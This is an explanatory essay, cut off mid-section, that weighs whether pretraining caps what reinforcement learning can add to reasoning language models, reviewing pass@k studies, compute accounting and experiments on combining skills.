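# Does pretraining limit what reasoning models can do, and which training compute matters?

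## How reasoning models are trained and what a pretraining ceiling would be

A reasoning model is a large language model that works through a problem in writing, often at great length, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. Developers build such a model in two main steps. They first train a neural network to predict text, using a very large body of writing and code. Then they train it further by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks in mathematics, programming and similar fields, a program checks the results, and training makes successful behaviour more likely.

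Researchers disagree about what RL adds to pretraining. If RL only makes a model more reliable at things it could already sometimes do after pretraining, then pretraining limits everything that comes after it, and a developer with a weak starting model cannot make up for it with more RL. This supposed limit is the pretraining ceiling. Whether it exists matters to developers dividing a budget between the two steps, and to forecasters and regulators deciding which computation to count. People use the word "ceiling" for several different claims, which are easier to tell apart once the stages of training are clear.

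### What each stage learns from

In the first stage, pretraining, the network is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The network reads a stretch of text and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

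Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain pretraining loss, the usual measure of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", "like" 0.5 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.02 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91. Their average, 2.30, is the loss on that sentence, also called log-perplexity. A model that gave every token a probability of 0.1 would have the same loss. If further training raises the probability of "chocolate" to 0.16, the loss falls to 1.61, which corresponds to a probability of 0.2 per token. Lower loss is better, and developers compute the average over text held out from training.

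OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes this loss as a common measure for the industry, and reports about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the company's recent models. It also acknowledges two limitations that matter for any argument about ceilings: nobody knows the lowest loss that the data permit, and chain-of-thought reasoning, the written working that gives reasoning models their name, greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its loss. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the score varies with the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, so comparisons between model families need care.

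Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and hasn't been specifically trained to answer questions. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that base models often give unformatted or nonsensical replies to a question given on its own, but also produce correct solutions to hard problems when given enough attempts.

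Many developers now add a shorter stage after pretraining, called midtraining, which *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes as a computational middle ground between pretraining and later training. Midtraining still uses next-token prediction, but on selected data such as mathematics, code and worked reasoning. For the open model Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion to adapt the model to long inputs, according to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025). The institute calls the model produced by all three stages "Olmo 3 Base". So a "base model" in an experiment may already have been trained on a good deal of worked reasoning, and any limit measured from it reflects midtraining as well as pretraining.

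The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on worked examples of the wanted output, again by predicting tokens. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on chess to study all the stages together. Its SFT loss covered only the response, not the prompt, which is common practice. The examples may come from people or from a stronger model. Training on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. It brings in solutions from outside, so gains from distillation do not refute a claim that RL alone cannot exceed the base model.

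In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates a complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, instead of imitating text. A checker then compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. Yue and colleagues define the reward as 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, and the goal of training as maximizing the average reward. That average is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, called pass@1. RLVR directly increases pass@1, but may or may not improve anything else.

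To turn rewards into adjustments, many developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model generates a group of rollouts for each task. The algorithm scores each rollout by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. A positive score makes the tokens of that rollout more likely, and a negative score makes them less likely. If one of 16 rollouts succeeds, it scores about +3.9 and each failure scores about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and every score is zero, so the model learns nothing from the compute used to generate the group. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, call such a group degenerate. The scores are also all zero if all 16 succeed.

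Pretraining grades every token, while RLVR in this basic form gives each attempt a single grade, however long it is. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that rollouts for the Olmo 3 reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

### Where the computation goes

Researchers measure training compute in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The standard estimate for pretraining is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. (In models that use only part of their network for each token, only the active parameters count.) If the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 was trained on the full 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens, the estimate is 6 × 32 billion × 5.9 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would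 have been trained on about 180 tokens per parameter. The 2022 "Chinchilla" analysis found that roughly 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. Developers go far beyond that because a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run.

SFT follows the same formula. For RL, Shen and colleagues count two operations per parameter to generate each rollout token, two to evaluate it under a frozen reference copy of the model, which keeps training from drifting too far, and six for the update. The total is 10 × parameters × rollout tokens, or 8 × parameters × rollout tokens without the reference copy. By their count, generating rollouts takes a fifth of the compute with the reference copy and a quarter without it.

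Measurements of time and energy give very different results. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier work in which rollouts took roughly 70, 85 and over 90 percent of the time in a training step. In their own tests, where responses were shorter, rollouts took 49 to 58 percent. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, Morrison and colleagues attribute 87 percent of the energy used in the model's own post-training to rollout generation. The processors that did the updates were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for rollouts.

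Rollouts are slow to generate because the model has to produce them one token after another, whereas in pretraining the whole text already exists and the hardware can process all its tokens at once. *SortedRL* (2026) traces the slowness mainly to memory. The hardware has to keep loading the model's weights and its record of the preceding text, and this loading limits the speed more than the arithmetic does. Long rollouts also hold up short ones if the update waits for the whole batch. And since each update changes the model, old rollouts no longer show what the current model would do, so the developer has to keep generating new ones.

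The choice of unit can therefore change the apparent size of RL by a factor of ten or more. The update stage of Olmo 3 32B Think processed about 18.7 billion tokens. At ten operations per parameter per token, that is 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, around half a percent of the pretraining estimate above. By Morrison and colleagues' figures, the model's own post-training took about 97,000 GPU-hours, which is 9 percent of the roughly 1.05 million used for the pretraining run. The 97,000 hours also include a smaller stage of preference training and any rollouts that never reached the update, but such differences are unlikely to account for most of the gap between the two percentages.

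### Why a task the base never solves teaches nothing

If one attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, because (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that all k fail. For a benchmark, researchers report the average pass@k over its problems.

If a model solves a task once in a thousand attempts on average (p = 0.001), a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one success with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6 percent. For a thousand attempts, the probability is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The model therefore looks nearly incapable of the task by pass@1 and fairly capable by pass@1000, even though both measures are accurate.

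| Chance that one attempt succeeds | A group of 16 contains a success | 1,000 attempts contain a success | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | almost 100% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 15% | almost 100% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 63% | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |

For RL, the column on groups of 16 matters most. At p = 0.1, most groups contain both successes and failures to compare. At p = 0.001, more than 98% of groups are degenerate, and the developer generates about 63 groups, or a thousand rollouts, for each one that carries any signal. If a rollout runs to 10,000 tokens, that is 10 million tokens per success, which is a lot but conceivable. If p is one in a million, one success on one task takes 10 billion tokens, more than half of what the update stage of Olmo 3 32B Think processed in its entire run. A single success would also raise p only slightly,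 so the next one would take nearly as many tokens.

The formula assumes that p is constant, but it changes during RL. Training on easier tasks may raise the chance of success on harder ones, so a task that the model first solved once in a million attempts could reach one in a hundred, often enough for RL to learn from the successes. The two sides mainly dispute how far a model can improve in this way. Developers can also help by rewarding intermediate steps or by supplying worked solutions through SFT, although the worked solutions bring in knowledge from outside the model.

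Pass@k is less reliable at high k. In mathematics, a model can reason wrongly and still reach the right number, and more attempts make this more likely. Code that has to pass a set of tests is much harder to get right by luck, so high-k results are somewhat easier to trust in programming.

### Three claims that share a name

The strict claim is that RL cannot reach anything to which the base model gives zero probability. The logic is hard to fault, since RLVR reinforces only attempts that the model makes. But a language model gives every possible token some probability, however tiny, so in principle nothing is out of reach. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even tokens drawn at random would produce a correct solution. For a solution of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the chance per attempt is 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰. A token's probability is exactly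 zero only when a developer samples with a cut-off that discards the least likely tokens, as many do.

If RL alone taught a model to solve tasks on which its base model did no better than random tokens, that would count against the strict claim in its non-trivial form. This has happened outside language. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi from self-play, with no human games to imitate. But even a game between two beginners usually has a winner, so AlphaZero had something to learn from at the start. Shen and colleagues point out that this approach isn't yet practical for language, because there are far too many possible actions and an untrained model would get far too few rewards.

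The practical claim is that the base model gives some solutions too little probability for RL to find them with a realistic amount of compute, even if that probability isn't zero. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) starts from a similar premise, that the success of RL depends critically on the range of outputs that the pretrained model makes likely enough to explore. The claim would be refuted if a base model failed a set of tasks in many thousands of attempts, then solved most of them on the first try after training with RL alone on a realistic amount of compute. The number of attempts has to be large because a task with a 0.001 chance of success per attempt goes unsolved in 16 attempts 98 percent of the time, and one with a 0.002 chance goes unsolved in a thousand attempts about 14 percent of the time. A report that the base model never solved a task therefore means little without the number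 of attempts. Researchers would also need to check the training data for solutions that came from a stronger model. Even a well-supported practical ceiling holds only for a given amount of compute, and it would rise if rollouts took less compute.

The economic claim is weaker still, and probably matters most to someone with a budget. It says that RL might reach an ability, but more pretraining would get there at lower cost. If additional pretraining raised the chance of success on a whole family of tasks from one in a million to one in a thousand, it would save about 999,000 attempts for each first success, on every task in the family, and the developer would pay for it only once. Whether this saves money overall depends on how much the pretraining costs and how well RL on some of the tasks carries over to the rest. The evidence against this claim would be pairs of models with equal total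 compute in which the one with less pretraining and more RL performed better. One such pair would settle the question only for that compute budget, because the better split may change with scale. The result might also hold only for the unit used to measure compute, because FLOP and GPU-hours give very different measures of the same RL run.

Someone can consistently deny the practical ceiling and accept the economic one, which matters when comparing the three positions that divide the field. The first is that RL only brings out what pretraining put there. Yue and colleagues draw that conclusion about current RLVR methods from their pass@k experiments, and OpenAI describes fine-tuning and RL as ways to elicit a pretrained model's latent capabilities. The second is that RL adds capability of its own, for instance by combining skills the base model has into ones it lacked for all practical purposes.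 The third is that the two stages multiply each other's returns, so a better base model gains more from each unit of RL, and developers who neglect either stage waste part of what they spent on the other.

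## The case that RL only brings out what pretraining put there

Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, holds the broadest version of this view. In the essay that proposes pretraining loss as a common measure, he describes AI development as building a large computer, using it to pretrain a model on a huge unstructured dataset, and then applying "prompting, finetuning or reinforcement learning" to elicit what is latent in the model. In his account, new capabilities appear during pretraining, and nobody can predict them well. One of his examples is reasoning models, which came about because GPT-4 could already use chain-of-thought reasoning well and OpenAI then set out to elicit that ability.

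Pachocki calls this picture simplified and admits that algorithmic progress can blur the line between phases. In 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence*, he doubted whether pretraining and RL should count as separate stages, but maintained that reasoning models "are rooted in a model that has learned through pre-training".

On this view, RL does the same kind of thing as a good prompt. If so, it should be possible to get most of what RL adds from the original model with less compute, for example by letting it try many times, showing it a few examples or adjusting its internal activations. Without such a test, calling a skill "latent" explains nothing, since anyone can say that about a skill once RL has produced it.

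### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue and colleagues ran the best-known test in April 2025. They compared models before and after RLVR and gave both versions the same number of attempts at each problem, from 128 to 1,024 depending on the benchmark. For mathematics they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Other groups had applied RL to these base models without SFT first. The problems ranged from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American competition for strong high-school students.

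The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. Two models that RL had made especially strong on AIME24, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started nearly 30 percent ahead of their base models but ended behind them. The same crossover occurred in programming and visual mathematics.

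The base and RL-trained models also solve mostly the same problems. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems, and the RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the RL-trained model solved one problem that the base model didn't and failed four that the base model solved.

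To watch this happen during training, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Stage of RL | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
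| 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, pass@1 nearly tripled while pass@256 fell by five points. Most of that fall came late in training, and some of it may reflect overtraining on a small set of problems. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes over the same 2,000 problems. Between steps 150 and 450, the model gained 16 points on problems it had trained on and 3 on new ones.

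Another of their results fits badly with the statement that base models consistently win at large k. They compared six RL algorithms on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. With 256 attempts per problem, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model, at 96.4 to 97.4 percent against 96.2. That is a difference of one to six problems on a benchmark where all the models score near the maximum, so it hardly shows that RL widened the range of problems a model can solve. But the evidence is better described as the base model catching up with the trained models than as overtaking them.

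Yue and colleagues also tested whether reduced randomness explains why the RL-trained model fails on some problems the base model can solve. They raised the RL-trained model's sampling temperature, which flattens its token probabilities, until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. It did slightly better, but still fell short of the base model.

Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions written by its much stronger R1, and the distilled model beat its base at every number of attempts tested. This is a useful control because it shows that pass@k can detect a real widening in the range of problems a model can solve, and that further training doesn't automatically narrow that range.

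Yue and colleagues also sampled 16 answers from each model to each of two AIME24 problems. The RL-trained model's answers were among those the base model was most likely to give, judged by the average probability the base model assigned to each token. I'd put little weight on this result.

Two problems are a very small sample, and an average loss hides individual steps that the model is very unlikely to take. A single token with a one-in-a-million probability adds only 0.014 to the average loss of a thousand-token solution, but it makes the whole solution a million times less likely.

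### What RL gains and loses, question by question

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to more attempts and tracked individual questions. They allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts in mathematics and 1,024 or 2,048 on most other tasks, and counted a question as solved if any attempt passed the check. If a model fails all 8,192 attempts at a question, its chance of success per attempt is below about 1 in 2,700, with 95 percent confidence.

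| RL-trained model | Solved before and after RL | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses exceed gains in every row. The ProRL result matters particularly because NVIDIA designed ProRL as a long training run, and its developers claim that it expands what a model can solve. Four of those developers are also Wu's co-authors.

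However, the benchmarks left little room for gains. Given thousands of attempts, the model ProRL started from already solved 91 percent of the mathematics questions. Outside mathematics, it left 705 questions unsolved, but 332 of those came from SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, and a model can't reason its way to a fact it lacks. The benchmarks therefore partly explain why there were few gains, but they don't explain the losses as easily.

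The totals also don't show how much RL can change on questions a model could already solve. On one graph-colouring task, the starting model almost never succeeded in one attempt but reached 90 percent with 4,096 attempts. ProRL succeeded 88 percent of the time on the first try. This counts as elicitation by the definition used here, but a user with no program to pick the one good answer out of thousands would have called the starting model incapable.

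Wu and colleagues also ran SFT and RL from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same dataset. On Minerva, RL solved 41 percent of problems with one attempt and SFT solved 36 percent. With 256 attempts, SFT solved 67 percent, the base model 63 percent and RL 55 percent. SFT matched or widened the base model's coverage on all six benchmarks, while RL narrowed it on four and widened it on the two AIME sets. Unlike RL, SFT gives the model worked solutions to imitate, so the comparison supports the idea that new solutions have to come from outside the model.

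### Why RL tends to stay within the base model's outputs

RLVR is usually on-policy, which means that the model learns from its own current attempts. Wu and colleagues work out what an ideal version of such training would do. Suppose that a base model answers a question correctly with probability c, and that training increases the reward while changing the model's output probabilities as little as possible. The best solution then multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. The new chance of success is

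c′ = eᵝc / (1 − c + eᵝc),

where β sets how much the reward counts against staying close to the base model. Put more simply, training multiplies the odds of success by eᵝ. If eᵝ is 9, a chance of 0.1 becomes 0.5, a chance of 0.001 becomes about 0.009, and a chance of one in a million becomes nine in a million.

RL of this kind raises the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so if the base model uses one correct method a hundred times less often than another, the trained model does too. Training changes how often the model uses the methods it already has, without adding new ones.

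Real training falls short of the ideal because it reinforces only the responses that the model happens to sample. Yue and colleagues call the base model's habits a double-edged sword. A language model would almost never earn a reward without them, but they also keep nearly every attempt close to what the base model would have written anyway. An attempt that strays is likely to be nonsense and earn no reward, so training makes straying even rarer.

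The mathematics supports a weaker limit than the word "leash" suggests. A large enough eᵝ could raise a solution's probability from one in a million to one half, and Wu and colleagues accept that reweighting can bring solutions within practical reach for the first time. Pass@k can also never fall under the ideal update, so the losses in their table must come from something the derivation leaves out, such as limited sampling or training on one question changing the answers to others. Wu and colleagues say that identifying the cause would take experiments that change one component of training at a time.

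### What changes inside the model

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from a model's internal activity during RL. Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents this activity as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. People can often identify what a feature responds to. The team trained a single autoencoder on 13 snapshots of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, from before RL to step 600, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout.

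Most of the change occurred in about ten features near the model's output. The features RL strengthened responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the marks that set off formulas. Those it weakened responded more to the content of the problem, such as objects and units.

Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the original model's activity without any RL. Its score rose from 5 to 19.2 percent, about level with the RL-trained model's 17.5 percent. This is weaker support for Pachocki than it appears, because the score counted an answer only if the model wrapped it in the required tags. When they ignored the tags, the original model scored 27.5 percent, the adjusted one 33.3 and the RL-trained one 30.8, with overlapping margins of error. So this short RL run mainly taught the model to put its answers in the tags, and there was little improvement in reasoning for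 the added features to reproduce.

They also took 29 GSM8K problems that another small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model failed these problems when it always chose its most likely next token, but solved all 29 when given 64 random attempts at each. This agrees with the elicitation view, though the test was easy. A single random attempt succeeded 23.5 percent of the time on average, far above the one-in-a-thousand or one-in-a-million chances where a practical ceiling would matter.

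The evidence from prompting is more mixed. A few worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6 to 74.8 percent, almost the 76.0 percent that RL achieved without examples. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised the score from 36.0 to 45.2 percent, only about a third of the gain from RL, which reached 61.4 percent.

Longer training also changed the result. The first run had seemed to level off, but Du and colleagues traced this to a schedule that shrank each update towards zero. When they continued for 2,000 steps with updates of constant size, accuracy regardless of tags rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, which they call a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. They didn't report whether the original model could have solved the newly solved problems with enough attempts. The gain therefore doesn't refute the elicitation view, though it shows that a short run can make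 RL look more superficial than it is.

### How much of the base model's success is luck?

Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64 percent chance of including the right one. Models don't guess evenly, but a base model that reasons badly in many different ways might still reach correct answers by luck if it gets many attempts. Luck would also favour the base model over the RL model, because RL makes final answers less varied. Wu and colleagues found that the entropy of answers, a measure of their variety, was about half as high for ProRL as for the model it started from.

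Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain the base model's correct answers. They removed AIME24 problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30, and the two models' pass@k curves still crossed. They also read each model's solutions to problems it solved less than 5 percent of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On the filtered AIME24, the base model had one for 5 of 6, after they set aside one ambiguous case, and the RL-trained model for 4 of 6.

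These checks help, but the AIME numbers are tiny and validity is partly a matter of judgment. Yue and colleagues print two base-model solutions as correct. In one, the model has to find how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items. It sets up the right equation, but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and treats 437 plus 468 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the model reaches the correct answer, 73, by a sound method with faulty arithmetic.

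The programming results answer the objection better, because luck matters much less in programming and the curves still crossed. But the programming experiments, which had the most trustworthy checker, didn't start from base models. One started from a Qwen model that had already been through instruction training, and another from a model distilled from R1. Most of Wu and colleagues' comparisons also start from distilled models. These experiments show that RL adds little coverage beyond that of the model it starts from, which is a somewhat different claim from saying that pretraining sets the limit.

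### From current methods to RL in general

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current RLVR. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters in the original experiments, and their own runs were short. When they increased the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly at large k, but they could run only 220 steps. They explicitly leave open whether RL on a larger scale would eventually surpass the base model.

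In a later conference talk, Yue and colleagues responded to the objection about size with a preliminary test of Mistral's Magistral Medium, and reported that the conclusion held for this "near-frontier" system. Frontier models have improved a lot since that mid-2025 model, but the test is still the closest this line of evidence comes to the largest developers' RL runs.

In the same talk, Yue and colleagues explain why RL could discover new strategies in Go but apparently not in language. They estimate the number of possibilities at about 10⁷⁶⁸ for Go and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for language, and point to three features of current methods: models explore by varying one token at a time, rewards are sparse, and the base model's tendencies steer the search. They suggest rewarding intermediate steps, building new attempts on earlier ones, training on more varied tasks, and letting models interact with tools and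 outside information. Each of these could loosen the limit without changing pretraining, so their explanation gives no reason to expect the limit to hold for every kind of RL.

Pachocki's claim has no such restriction, so it covers RL as OpenAI practises it, at a scale outside researchers can't reproduce. OpenAI could compare its own models' pass@k results before and after RL, but the essay gives pretraining losses and examples of what the models can do instead.

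## The case that RL adds capabilities of its own

Before large language models, RL systems often started from scratch and learned skills that nobody had shown them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) contrast this record with the recent finding that RL adds little to a pretrained model. In a blog post on the same work, Yuan and colleagues call AlphaZero the most famous example of such learning. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, imitated human games before improving through RL, whereas AlphaZero became the stronger player through self-play alone.

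In a 2025 essay on the "era of experience", David Silver, who led both projects at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, argue more generally that AI systems should learn mainly by acting in an environment and observing the results, because imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people already know. Unlike a reward for winning, pretraining penalizes a brilliant move that no person would have played, because it measures the model against human text.

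The precedent applies only partly to language models. Shen and colleagues note that a language model has so many possible outputs, and would receive so few rewards early on, that RL without pretraining is impractical, so its RL begins after pretraining.

AlphaZero also had an opponent that improved as fast as it did, because the opponent was a copy of itself. An evenly matched opponent helps because RL learns from the contrast between successes and failures. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the chance that a group of G rollouts contains both, 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ, and shows that it peaks when the chance of success, p, is one half. Self-play keeps p near one half throughout training. With a fixed set of mathematics problems, the model soon masters the easy ones and may never solve the hard ones, and it learns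 nothing from either. Developers therefore need another source of tasks at the right difficulty, and the main experiments on this side of the debate differ mostly in how they provide it.

### Longer runs and larger models

NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) ran RL on a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than was usual, on a wide mix of tasks. It reports that the trained model succeeded on some tasks that the starting model had failed at every number of attempts tested. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) singles out a set of two-dimensional puzzles made of letters as the tasks where ProRL expanded what the model could do.

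Unusual puzzles leave more room for such gains than competition mathematics does. But in Wu and colleagues' tests, the questions that a second version of ProRL could no longer solve outnumbered the ones it newly solved. The two sets of results are compatible if long RL adds some capabilities on a few unfamiliar kinds of task and loses a little elsewhere. ProRL's varied training data also makes it hard to tell which tasks produced the gains, a criticism Sun and colleagues make of this kind of evidence in general.

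A model this small may also have gaps that more pretraining would have filled. Shen and colleagues' chess models give this objection some support. Pass@16 rose sharply at the start of RL in their smallest model, which had 20 million parameters, but stayed nearly flat or fell slightly in larger models.

*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports a different pattern in a model of about a trillion parameters that went straight from pretraining to RL. The model's pass@1024 rose early in the run and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing. The paper concludes that RL first expands the range of problems a model can solve and then makes the model more reliable within that range.

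The early rise shows that the decline Yue and colleagues measured in smaller models isn't a general law, but it doesn't show that the model learned new methods. If RL raised the chance of solving a problem on each attempt from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500, pass@1024 would go from 19 to 87 percent, and the model might still be using a method it had occasionally used before RL. *Ring-Zero* itself describes the new reasoning patterns as dormant after pretraining, which is close to what Pachocki means by latent.

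### Combining skills the model already has

Competition problems don't reveal which skills a model had before RL, so Yuan and colleagues designed a task where they could control this. They wrote 25 short functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or doubling every character. Each function had a meaningless name, such as func_16, so no model could guess from the name what it did.

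Yuan and colleagues first taught the functions to an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, one at a time. The model saw a function's definition and predicted its output. They kept the correct predictions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so that it had to remember what each function's name meant. In the RL stage, the model had to apply one function to the output of another. It received a reward only for the correct final string, and saw neither definitions nor worked solutions. The test problems combined functions that the RL stage hadn't used.

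One test problem asks for func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))), which the model has to solve from the inside out:

1. func_2 removes the vowels, so "htoek" becomes "htk".
2. func_14 doubles every character, so "htk" becomes "hhttkk".
3. func_10 alternates lower and upper case, so "hhttkk" becomes "hHtTkK".

Before RL, the model applied a single function to the original string and stopped at "hToEk". After RL on single functions, it removed the vowels and alternated the case but skipped the doubling, which gave "hTk". After RL on pairs of functions, it first doubled the letters of the original string, which gave "hHtToOeEkK". It then identified the functions as nested and reworked the problem several times before reaching the right answer, "hHtTkK".

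So RL on pairs had taught the model to pass each result on to the next function, even with three functions, though it had practised with only two. Before RL, however, the model also confused two of the functions, describing func_14 as the one that alternates case, so the example isn't a perfect case of a model that had learned all the parts and lacked only the ability to combine them.

The results across the test set show the difference more clearly.

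| Training after the model learned the functions | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90 percent. If the model had applied functions one after another at that accuracy, it would have solved about 81 percent of two-function problems and 73 percent of three-function problems. It solved far fewer, so it was failing to combine the functions. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the errors on three-function problems and found that the models without RL on pairs of functions mostly ignored or misread the nesting. After RL on pairs, the model never ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining errors came from getting a single function wrong.

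The fine-tuning comparison is informative because the model generated the solutions itself, as it does in RL. Fine-tuning did much worse than RL here, without the outside solutions that helped SFT in Wu and colleagues' comparison. One possible reason is that RL also makes failed attempts less likely, whereas fine-tuning only imitates successes.

With more attempts per problem, the results depended on difficulty. On problems with one or two functions, the pre-RL model caught up with the RL-trained one, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On problems with five functions, RL's advantage grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with roughly a thousand. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier experiments missed such gains because they used tasks that the base model could already solve with enough attempts, so RL put little pressure on the model to learn anything new. The high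 starting coverage in Wu and colleagues' mathematics benchmarks fits this explanation. RL widened the model's coverage but did not make it reliable, since it still failed most five-function problems on the first try.

Other experiments on combining skills have had mixed results. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. RL on chains of three to five parts produced large gains when the earlier SFT had included two-part chains, but none when it hadn't, even though the model could do each part separately. *Select and Improve* notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ partly because Yuan and colleagues started RL with pairs, which their model, Llama 3.1, sometimes got right. A model that has never chained two calculations will rarely complete three to five, so nearly all its groups of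 rollouts would fail. Llama 3.1 was also pretrained on a lot of code, in which function calls are often nested.

*OMEGA* (2025) tested whether models trained with RL on two separate math skills could combine them. The training often brought accuracy on each skill above 69 percent, but the models usually failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues reply that the training never rewarded combining the skills. Their own model failed in the same way when they trained it with RL on single functions.

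That reply is incomplete, because Sun and several of the *OMEGA* researchers later trained a model that learned to combine skills without being rewarded for combining them. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball. Some training problems had a moving container and others had gravity, but none had both. On several such combinations, success rose from near zero to 60–70 percent. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference from mathematics to the structure of code, since a program can often combine two parts by including both. A mathematics problem that needs two skills may also need an idea about how they fit together.

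*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) builds a theory on results like these, in which RL improves performance on unfamiliar tasks by recombining familiar steps. Its experiments reuse 24 of Yuan and colleagues' functions, so they add little evidence about less artificial problems. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own work. An artificial task lets researchers rule out that the model learned the answers in pretraining, but skills in real mathematics or programming have no clear boundaries, and nobody can list the ones a base model lacks.

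### Starting from no successes at all

Sun and colleagues also tried a family of puzzles that the starting model couldn't solve at all. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. In their version, the model writes the factory as a short program in a new syntax described in the prompt. In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the model must write a factory that accepts any tape containing a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

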